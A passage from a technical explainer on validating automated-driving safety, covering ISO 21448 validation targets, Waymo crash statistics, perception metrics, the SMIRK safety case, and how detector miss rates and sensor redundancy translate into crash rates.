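ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, gives developers a procedure for calculating the distance. They first set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they consider tolerable. They then translate it into a validation target, a test result that would show they have met the criterion. Betschinske and colleagues set out the procedure using the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. With invented numbers, it works like this:

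1. The hazard is that the car brakes for an object that does not exist, and the vehicle behind runs into it.
2. The benchmark is how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose this is once per million kilometers.
3. The acceptance criterion, A, is then one rear-end collision per million kilometers, or fewer if the developer adds a safety factor.
4. The validation target is τ = −ln(α) / A, where α is 1 − C. At 95 percent confidence, the car must drive 3 million km without once braking for nothing.

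This is the zero-failure bound again, and it is stricter than necessary because most false braking does not cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues review ten ways to reduce the distance. One is to divide the acceptance criterion by the probability that false braking leads to harm:

acceptable rate of false braking = A / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃).

Here P₁ is the probability that a vehicle is following closely enough to be at risk, P₂ the probability that its driver then cannot avoid the collision, and P₃ the probability that the collision is severe enough to count. If these are 20, 25 and 100 percent, the product is 0.05. The allowed rate of false braking is then once per 50,000 km, and the required test distance falls to 150,000 km. But if the true product is 0.1, this target allows twice as much false braking as it should.

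Another approach counts how often the car's software predicts a collision that isn't coming, which has to happen before the car brakes for nothing. Most of these false predictions may be too brief or uncertain to trigger the brakes. Suppose tests show that at most one in 20 triggers them. The acceptable rate of false predictions is then one per 2,500 km. The error probabilities of the two estimates add up, so each can be at most 2.5 percent, half of the 5 percent allowed in total. The developer therefore needs about 9,200 km of driving without a false prediction, plus the data used to establish the one in 20.

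The required distance falls from three million kilometers to fewer than ten thousand, and the engineers learn something about why the car brakes. But the one-in-20 figure applies only to a particular version of the software in particular traffic. Developers would like to estimate it from recordings made with earlier cars, but there is no established way to show that such recordings are equivalent to new ones.

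Some reductions in the required test distance come from statistical choices alone. The standard's example uses 67 percent confidence, and raising it to 99 percent makes the test about four times as long. Bayesian statistics start from a prior belief about the crash rate. A common choice, Jeffreys' prior, reduces the required distance from 3.0 to 1.9 times the average distance human drivers cover between crashes. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a prior that favors no particular rate, which brings the factor back to 3.

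They conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road driving, and describe their individual ratings as subjective. Continental funded the work, and one of its engineers, Kamil Klonecki, co-wrote the white paper. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can split the overall criterion further, with separate targets for each class of scenario in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. Each split makes the tests smaller but adds another link that developers have to justify in the safety case.

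### What Waymo's mileage shows

A large driverless fleet now exists, unlike in 2019. By the end of June 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271 million miles (437 million km) with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares all its crashes, regardless of fault, with benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates.

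The first two columns of figures below are Waymo's own. The counts and intervals follow from them, on the Poisson assumptions above:

| Crashes involving | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied crashes, humans and Waymo | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 and 3 | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 and 78 | 78–86% |
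| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 and 185 | 79–84% |

These intervals leave out any uncertainty in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is larger. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes. It rose as the miles accumulated, from 92 percent in an earlier update to 94 percent at the end of March 2026 and 95 percent in June.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. In the first, Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million miles. The second, a follow-up over 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In that study, Waymo also reported 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)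 reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with driver assistance, Waymo had 86 and 90 percent fewer such claims, respectively.

Waymo took part in much of this research, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same places and years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that in Austin, one of the four cities in the average, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate.

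This is strong evidence of a positive risk balance for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo drives. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to reverse a reduction of 80 percent. The evidence does not extend to other roads, and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). It is also weaker for deaths. Waymo's total has nearly reached the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but that bound requires an unchanged car to drive the whole distance without a death, and Waymo's total combines years of software releases.

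### Why the count does not validate perception or the next release

A crash rate measures the safety of the whole vehicle in its surroundings. If the detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the sidewalk or jumps back in time, the miss doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Like the overall risk balance, the total crash rate can also hide a decline in safety for a small group such as wheelchair users. Three serious crashes are too few to show which component needs work. Measuring the detector's miss rate requires comparing its output with reference data.

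Testing the next software release is a different problem. On the streets where Waymo operates, the human benchmark implies one crash with serious injury or death per 4.7 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new release is better than that, the fleet must drive 14 million miles without such a crash. This takes three and a half weeks at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported. A company with a large fleet can thus find out fairly quickly whether a release is worse than human drivers, but passengers and everyone around the cars bear the risk in the meantime.

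Showing that the release is no worse than the previous software takes much longer. Waymo's rate is about one serious crash per 90 million miles, so the release would have to drive about 271 million miles without one, which would take nearly 16 months. Any software update in that period would restart the count. Waymo therefore also puts its system through a separate safety review.

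## Testing a perception network: data, reference measurements and metrics

To count the pedestrians that a detector misses, engineers drive a car with its production sensors through real traffic, record the sensor data and establish separately what was in each scene. They can then run any version of the perception software on the recording and compare its output with these reference data.

### Replaying recorded roads

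Wood and colleagues rely mainly on reprocessing recorded data to validate sensors and sensor fusion. They consider purely synthetic sensor data insufficient because the real world is too complex. Engineers feed time-stamped recordings into either the software alone or the software and the car's own computer together, with timing accurate enough to reproduce the original drive.

During reprocessing, the software's output does not affect its input. If new software detects a pedestrian earlier than the old software did, the car in the recording still drives as it did before. Every version therefore receives identical data, which makes comparisons fair, but engineers cannot see what the camera would have recorded if the car had braked.

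Recordings contain few rare events, so the white paper adds two sources of test data. Engineers can add noise to synthetic input to look for corner cases, the unusual combinations of conditions in which the software fails. They can also stage rare events on a proving ground, for instance by rolling a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van.

Wood and colleagues set four conditions for this kind of evidence:

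1. Engineers must validate the replay environment itself. If it delivers lidar data 50 milliseconds late, an object that the car approaches at 50 km/h appears 70 centimeters too far away.
2. The recordings must be representative. This takes a statistically significant amount of data, which engineers can plan with equivalence classes, and a sufficiently exhaustive description of what the sensors may encounter within the ODD.
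3. The reference data must suit the component under test. A precise laser scan can confirm the distance to a traffic light but not its color.
4. The validation data must be separate from the data that developers used to build the system.

None of these conditions has a threshold. The white paper is more specific about satellite positioning, where the reference system is usually close to ten times as accurate as the device under test. By the same rule, checking whether a detector places pedestrians within 50 centimeters of their true position would require a reference accurate to about 5 centimeters.

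Reference data for objects usually depend on human judgment. Annotators draw the boxes by hand or correct boxes drafted by a neural network. Correcting drafts is faster but carries a risk of common-cause failure. If the drafting network overlooks a person in dark clothes, a tired annotator and the detector under test may overlook the same person, and the comparison then won't count the detector's miss as an error.

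### Counting hits and misses

A detector almost never draws the same box as the reference, so engineers need a rule for deciding when two boxes mark the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The pedestrian between the vans has a reference box 40 pixels wide and 110 high. If the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 30 × 110 = 3,300 pixels and together cover 5,500, so the IoU is 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33.

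Many tests require an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first box counts as a true positive. The second produces both a false negative, because the pedestrian has no matching box, and a false positive, because the box has no matching pedestrian. A car that acted on the second box might still brake correctly.

Two ratios summarize the count:

- Precision is the share of detections that are correct: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
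- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).

Both depend on the confidence threshold. In the following invented example, the reference data contain four pedestrians and the detector produces five boxes. Each row shows the result when the threshold is just low enough to include that row's box.

| Confidence of the box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
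|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 0.40 | No | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

Average precision combines all thresholds into one number. One multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth pedestrian, whom the detector never finds, adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all object classes. If the same detector scores 0.91 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80.

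### Which misses matter

Every number in the table would be the same whether the fourth pedestrian stood 15 meters or 150 meters ahead of the car.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the difference as braking effort. For each object that a detector misses, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and take the highest value during the miss. For a stationary object straight ahead, their equations reduce to

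a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian at 15 meters requires 8.9 m/s², and the one at 150 meters 0.7 m/s². The first figure exceeds the roughly 7 m/s² of a car that stops from 50 km/h in 14 meters, so such a car would hit the pedestrian even if it detected the person at that moment. For the pedestrian at 150 meters, the detector still has several seconds to correct its mistake.

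A separate metric for phantom objects measures how much speed the car would lose by braking for them. In one recording, a detector reported a nonexistent object about 20 meters ahead for 19 seconds. The car would never have braked hard for it, but would have slowed by 26 km/h in total.

Kaul and colleagues applied their measures to two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds the researchers had chosen for a critical error. A developer could therefore raise a detector's mAP considerably by removing errors that hardly matter. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and the calculation does not account for lanes or traffic rules. The measures are meant to find failures worth a closer look, and Kaul and colleagues do not consider them a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its own perception.

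Other metrics penalize particular kinds of error:

- *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false ones. Precision is 100 percent and recall 56 percent. The proposed safety score is zero, because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom a collision would probably kill.
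- *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) distinguishes errors by direction. A car that places an obstacle too close tends to stop early, but one that places it too far away may hit it. The proposed metric therefore rejects a detection if its nearest surface lies too far behind the real one.
- *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about boxes that fail to cover the side of an obstacle facing the car. Standard measures treat this like any other misplacement.
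- *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection in one score, and its authors state that the score cannot guarantee the safety of a vehicle.

Giving a detector a score of zero for missing one cyclist is useful for flagging a serious error but is a poor way to rank errors, because a detector that misses ten cyclists also scores zero. The physical measures rank errors better but depend on assumptions about speed, reaction time and braking, so a detector that passes at 30 km/h may fail at 50 km/h.

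The choice of test images can also hide important misses. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examines CityPersons, a widely used set of street images. Researchers usually report results for its "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible. These limits can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car.

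Ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022 had miss rates of 9 to 11 percent on that subset, averaged over several permitted levels of false detections. For pedestrians less than 65 percent visible, such as a person starting to step out from between two vans, the nine detectors with published results had miss rates of 33 to 53 percent.

Feifel and colleagues propose using stopping distance to decide which pedestrians are most important. They calculate a distance of 22 meters, including a margin, for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in the CityPersons images, so they put clearly visible pedestrians of at least that height in a separate foreground group with its own miss rate. They also distinguish "ghost" detections, which have nothing to do with any pedestrian, from badly drawn boxes around real people, because ghosts disrupt driving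 more.

### How many pedestrians are enough

The zero-failure bound for kilometers also applies to encounters. If a detector finds every one of 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. To claim fewer than 1 in a million, the level Krook and colleagues derived for the most severe collisions, they need about 3 million pedestrians without a miss.

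Counting video frames overstates the evidence from a pedestrian detection test. At ten images a second, a camera takes 50 images of a person who stays in view for five seconds. These images show the same coat, light and background, so a detector that misses the person in one is likely to miss the person in the next. A test with 3,000 frames may therefore contain only 60 pedestrians. Even if the detector misses none of them, the test only supports the claim that its miss rate is below about 5 percent. Results for different people may also be correlated, for example if the test team recorded them all at one crossing on one sunny afternoon.

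Engineers must also define what counts as a miss over a whole encounter. A detector that loses a pedestrian in one of 50 frames has probably done no harm, but one that finds the pedestrian only in the last five frames has failed. A sensible definition would require stable detection before it is too late for the car to stop.

If annotators overlook one pedestrian in a thousand, the reference data for 3 million encounters will omit 3,000 of them. These pedestrians are probably harder to see than average, and the detector could miss all of them without affecting the result. Proving a miss rate of 1 in a million for a single detector is therefore unrealistic with hand-labeled data. Developers need several sensors whose errors are largely independent, or an argument that briefly missing a pedestrian rarely leads to a collision.

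### From a requirement to a deployed network

Wood and colleagues devote an appendix to building a neural network for a safety-related task, using the example of a 3D object detector that works on camera images and lidar data. The appendix covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer, and leaves out end-to-end models. It describes four steps and lists 22 kinds of evidence, called artifacts.

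In the define step, engineers turn the safety requirements for the whole system into measurable targets for the network. They decide which objects it must detect, in which lanes, how reliably, and how quickly on the car's computer. This produces four specifications, covering the dataset, the labels, the network's requirements and its performance indicators. Vague classes cause problems in the later steps. Unless someone decides whether a person on a Segway is a pedestrian or a cyclist, annotators will decide differently from one image to the next. Classes that are too similar, such as "child" and "grown-up person", lead to poor results, while a class as broad as "dynamic object" gives the planner too little information to react safely.

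In the Specify step, engineers assemble the data and design the network. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set to check progress during training and a test set to check the finished network. The images should show pedestrians who differ in size, pose and clothing, with varied backgrounds, weather, light and partial concealment. They should also include scenes without pedestrians, so that the network learns what is not a pedestrian. The evidence includes the labeled data and reports on label quality and on how well the data cover the ODD. Typical labeling errors are wrong classes, overlooked objects, misplaced or wrongly sized boxes, and two boxes for one partly hidden object.

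The appendix recommends a uniformly distributed dataset, in which rare conditions appear as often as common ones. This helps the network learn the rare ones, but an average over the dataset does not predict performance on the road. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians at night and 0.1 percent by day. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 1.05 percent. If only a tenth of real encounters happen at night, the rate on the road is 0.29 percent. Engineers can calculate the road rate from the test results only if they know how often each condition occurs on the road.

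**Develop and Evaluate.** Training minimizes a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Common loss functions don't account for how dangerous an error is. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a standard one doesn't distinguish between mistaking a person for road surface and mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can add terms that penalize dangerous errors more heavily, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that emphasizing rare, critical cases can make the network worse at ordinary ones.

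When the network fails on some test images, developers collect similar ones, add them to the training data and train it again. This improves the network but gradually makes the test set less useful for judging how the network will perform on new images. After twenty rounds of changes in response to the same test set, a good result may mean only that the developers have adapted the network to that set.

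The finished network is often too large for the car's computer, so engineers compress it. They store the weights with fewer digits, remove the less important ones or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Wood and colleagues warn that the choice of method considerably affects robustness. The network may give a pedestrian a score of 0.52 before compression and 0.48 afterwards, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Test results for the uncompressed network therefore do not apply to the compressed one, and engineers have to test again. The evidence from this step includes the training settings, the test reports and a record of the compression.

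**Deploy and Monitor.** After release, monitors check whether the network's input still resembles its training data and whether its output is plausible. The company collects reports on performance, corner cases and changes in the driving environment. If new kinds of vehicle or changed traffic rules mean the dataset is no longer representative, the developers return to the earlier steps.

### From a list of documents to an argument

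A company could produce all 22 artifacts without explaining why they make the detector safe enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), provides patterns for that explanation. Its method calls for 34 artifacts across six stages, which cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together these arguments form the safety case for the network.

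AMLAS covers much of the same work as the white paper's appendix but is stricter about testing. In addition to the developers' internal test data, it requires a separate set of verification data that must not influence training in any way, so that the repeated testing described above does not affect the final result. The appendix gives more attention to monitoring after release. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS applies to networks trained offline with labeled data, and that its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. Like the white paper, AMLAS leaves the required detection rate to the developer.

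Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, start from what can go wrong. They list 14 "safety concerns", each a possible source of a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448:

| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | The ODD cannot be specified in full detail; the data cover it incompletely; the world changes over time |
| Data | Information leaks between datasets; labels are poor; the data are biased; development data differ from data in the field |
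| Network | Training choices have side effects; confidence is hard to quantify; small input changes cause large output changes; nobody can follow how the network reaches its output |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation diverge; metrics ignore safety; behavior in rare cases remains unknown |

The list helps an assessor question evidence that looks complete, for example by checking for leakage between training and test data. If a developer shuffles video frames and divides them at random, almost identical images end up in both sets, and the detector scores well on people who also appear in its training images. Having recordings from the same neighborhood in both sets can cause milder leakage. Either kind can occur even when the datasets formally meet the white paper's condition that they be separate.

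Some concerns have no complete remedy. Since engineers cannot trace how a large network arrives at an output, they depend mostly on statistical tests, which in turn depend on the data. Abrecht and colleagues left remedies out of their list because remedies depend on the particular system and task.

### SMIRK, a safety case open to inspection

Companies rarely publish the evidence behind their perception systems. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from beginning to end for SMIRK, an emergency brake for a simulated car, and released its software, data and safety case. SMIRK is a Level 1 assistance function, well short of an ADS, but the same questions apply to its detector.

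SMIRK works in four steps. Radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor rejects the detection if the image differs too much from the training data. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can. The ODD is a country road on a clear day, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

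The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures. Developers trained the network on three of them, a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The verification data contained three others, a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Engineers from a different company, who had not worked on the network, carried out the verification on 208,884 images:

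| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% of images | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| False detections within 80 m | 0.1% of images | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Five-image sequences within 80 m with at least two misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. The monitor solved this problem but increased the number of missed pedestrians almost 18-fold. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combination meets every requirement, but for the last row this depends on which limit applies. Their specification requires 99 percent of sequences to have no more than one miss, while in their results they apply a limit of 3 percent. The version with the monitor does not meet the limit in the specification.

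The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 meters, and 2,546 of them were in the group of adult men, whose only member in the verification data was a road worker. This suggests that the monitor, trained on people in office and casual clothes, often treated him as something other than a pedestrian. One of the combined system's requirements is to identify pedestrians regardless of appearance, but the published counts imply that it missed him in about 9 percent of the images taken within 50 meters, compared with 3.2 percent overall. The safety case does discuss weaker results for children, who were harder to detect at a distance. Beyond 80 meters, outside the range of the requirements, the system missed the boy in about a quarter of the images.

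Borg and colleagues calculate accuracy, which must reach 93 percent within 80 meters, by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would therefore have scored only 96.3 percent. The network alone scored 96.1 percent, which corresponds to about one miss in 700, not one in 25.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 meters away while it approached at 58 km/h, and the car braked too late to slow noticeably. In 13 further scenarios with cubes, cones and similar shapes, the car never braked.

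These results cannot support a claim that the miss rate is very low. The verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures. Even if the walks were independent and the detector had missed nobody, they would support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 600. SMIRK is still valuable because outsiders can check its argument. They can find the changed limit and the road worker in the published tables, which they could not do if a company released only a summary.

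### How far to trust synthetic sensor data

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, and its developers describe the drawbacks. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone puts it there, so the network's training data contained very few objects other than pedestrians. Borg and colleagues had to add images of cylinders before the network could distinguish people from simple shapes. Real streets already contain trash cans, statues and advertisements with faces on them. The simulator also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature, and the team acknowledges that a more realistic one might have changed the results.

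Test data can differ from what the car will encounter, a problem Abrecht and colleagues call domain mismatch. When this happens, the measured miss rate is wrong by an unknown amount. For example, a rendered image can look realistic to a person but differ from a camera image in noise, blur or texture, and a network may react to those differences.

Synthetic tests have still become more common, partly because real recordings contain few dangerous situations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) interprets ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, as requiring developers to generate synthetic edge cases. It also argues that precision and recall on a fixed dataset hide local failures.

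In their system, one language model proposes a scenario, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and a second criticizes it. A simulator runs the revised version, and the results guide the next proposal. This can uncover dangerous arrangements that nobody had thought of, but it does not show whether a simulated camera or lidar responds to them as a real one would. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tests are valid only if the simulation represents the real world accurately. They also cite work in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation.

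Synthetic data are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a detector misses a simulated pedestrian in front of a white truck, engineers can rebuild the scene on a proving ground and see whether the real system also misses the person. Identifying a false alarm this way takes an afternoon. If the detector passes a million simulated scenes, the result is only as strong as the evidence that the simulation is accurate in the respects that affect the detector.

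Engineers can gather some of that evidence by recording a scene on a proving ground, recreating it in the simulator and running the same detector on both versions. The detector should miss the same pedestrians, at similar distances and with similar confidence. Agreement in dry daylight does not establish agreement in rain, so engineers must repeat the comparison for each condition in which they want to rely on the simulator. For training, Wood and colleagues allow synthetic data to fill in rare cases, as long as real data remain dominant.

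## From a perception error to a crash

Tests against reference data show how often a detector misses a pedestrian. Whether a miss leads to a collision depends on how long it lasts, how fast the car is moving and what the rest of the software does in the meantime.

### One second of missed detections

Take an ADS at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters a second. Suppose it needs 0.5 seconds to react once it detects a pedestrian, and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

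13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 7 + 16 = 23 meters.

If the detector misses the pedestrian for one more second, the car travels another 14 meters before it reacts, and its total stopping distance rises to about 37 meters. If the pedestrian is 30 meters ahead, the car stops 7 meters short without the extra delay, but hits the person at about 33 km/h with it.

At ten images a second, that extra second means ten misses in a row. Ten misses scattered over a longer approach would probably do no harm, because most systems have a tracker, software that follows each object from one image to the next, even through short gaps in detection.

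The miss rate per image doesn't show whether a detector misses pedestrians at random or misses the same ones every time. Two detectors can both have a recall of 95 percent, which means that they miss 5 percent of pedestrian appearances across all images. If the first misses independently at random, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in any given ten images in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the second detects 19 out of 20 pedestrians in every image they appear in and never detects the twentieth, a car that relies on it will fail to brake for one pedestrian in 20.

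When a real detector misses an object in one image, it tends to miss it in the next one too, though not always. Multiplying the miss probabilities for single images assumes that the misses are independent.

### The linking argument

A safety case has to connect the miss rate per image with the crash rate of the car. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues found in *The missing link* (2021) that existing safety cases left out this connection. One template they reviewed gives a limit of 89 crashes per million miles as an example of a claim about the vehicle. Its example of a claim about a component is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images. The template does not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

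Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the supplier Denso, propose a chain of calculations to fill the gap. Their example is an ADS that drives through a small city at up to 40 km/h and uses lidar to detect other cars at ten frames a second.

The chain starts with a vehicle-level hazard, which here is that the ADS interrupts its braking for too long while approaching a stopped car. The top claim limits the probability of any crash caused by a perception error, assuming that everything else works as designed. Developers divide this limit among the hazards and reserve a share for hazards that nobody has listed. To estimate that share, Salay and colleagues point to an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. Using the remaining 0.6 percent as the estimate assumes that automated cars will crash in the same kinds of situations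 as human drivers.

The next step is to find the patterns of misperception that can produce the hazard. The tracker in the example drops a car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that in the worst case, losing track of the car for 0.48 seconds makes a crash unavoidable. In that case, the loss begins about 20 meters from the stopped car, at full speed, and the ADS accelerates as if the road were clear. The 0.48 seconds add five frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. They treat every approach with 14 or more misses as hazardous, even if the misses are not consecutive. This overstates the danger, since the tracker would keep tracking the car through two separate runs of seven misses.

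They then split the crash probability into three factors:

- how often the car approaches a stopped car, which they set at once every 500 meters, as if one stood at every intersection
- how likely the hazardous pattern is during an approach
- how likely the pattern is to end in a crash, which they set at 100 percent to be cautious

Only the second factor depends directly on the detector. Because detectors do worse in some conditions than in others, the researchers calculate this factor separately for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 meters) and for all other scenes. They use recorded lidar frames with a car directly ahead and count only a failure to detect that car as an error.

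| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit of the miss rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, the longest approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

When scenes are weighted by how common they are, the pattern occurs in at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. With an approach every 500 meters, that means at most about one crash per 5,000 km. Human drivers average 300,000 km between crashes of any severity, according to the white paper. Salay and colleagues set no target in their example, and several of their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Still, the example translates a detection rate of about 95 percent per frame into a limit on the crash rate that an assessor can compare with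 human driving, and this limit is far above the human crash rate.

The calculation also shows that more evidence from crowded scenes would help. The detector did slightly better in these scenes, but they account for 89 percent of the calculated risk because the team tested only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the team had tested the same detector on 1,479 crowded frames with the same result, the limit would have improved to about one crash per 44,000 km.

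When developers retrain the network, they only have to measure the miss rates again and recalculate, as long as the tracker and the braking stay the same. This makes the method practical for software that changes often.

The weak point is the last row of the table, which treats the misses as independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for typical cars, but they expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. Suppose the detector keeps missing one stopped car in 1,000, perhaps because that car is under a tarpaulin. The hazardous pattern then occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit, and the automated car could crash once every 500 km. The average miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the uncertainty of the test.

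### Redundant sensors and shared causes

If lidar misses the car under the tarpaulin, a camera or radar may still find it. Suppose a vehicle has two perception channels, each of which misses 1 object in 1,000, and it reacts when either channel detects something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 time in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that also defeats the other. Both then miss the object about

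0.001 × 0.05 = 1 time in 20,000.

A small share of common causes thus makes the combined system 50 times worse. It also limits the benefit of improving the channels. If the shared fraction stays at 5 percent, halving each channel's miss rate would cut the first figure to a quarter but the second only to a half.

Cameras, radar and lidar often fail for different reasons. For example, low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distances correctly. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that a second sensor does not fix. If the software has the wrong position or angle for a sensor, it puts objects in the wrong place even though the sensor appears to work normally. An angle error of one degree shifts an object 50 meters away by almost 90 centimeters. Software can also freeze or delay the data before fusion.

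Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two channels that each fail with probability p:

probability that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p².

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example with 5 percent shared causes, ρ is about 0.05.

The researchers measured the error correlation ρ for pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. It was between 0.71 and 0.74 when both networks had the same training data, and between 0.57 and 0.66 when they had separate data. Using different architectures made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second network eliminates only about 40 percent of the first one's errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made each network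 less accurate.

They also imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but still not enough for the full benefit of independence. These are toy problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not carry over directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. The results do show that a developer cannot assume two networks are independent just because they have separate training data and designs.

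Measuring the correlation between real sensors takes a lot of data. For two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 to have a combined miss rate near 1 in a million, ρ must be around 0.001 or lower. Showing that ρ is this low takes about 2.7 million observations of both channels, according to the formula in the same paper, while testing the complete system directly would take about 3 million.

### Mobileye's case for separate channels

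Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving technology, designs its two perception subsystems to be independent. One uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that the probability of the whole system missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities of each subsystem missing it.

Validating the channels separately is attractive because it would take much less data. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a system that merges raw sensor data before it builds a model of the surroundings would need hundreds of millions of hours of data to validate each software update, while a separate channel would need only tens of thousands. Elsewhere, Mobileye compares tens of thousands of hours with "millions". The larger contrast is roughly what multiplication implies, since 10,000 times 10,000 is 100 million.

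The design has other advantages even if the subsystems are not completely independent. If one fails, the car can continue with the other, and Mobileye can sell the camera subsystem separately for driver assistance.

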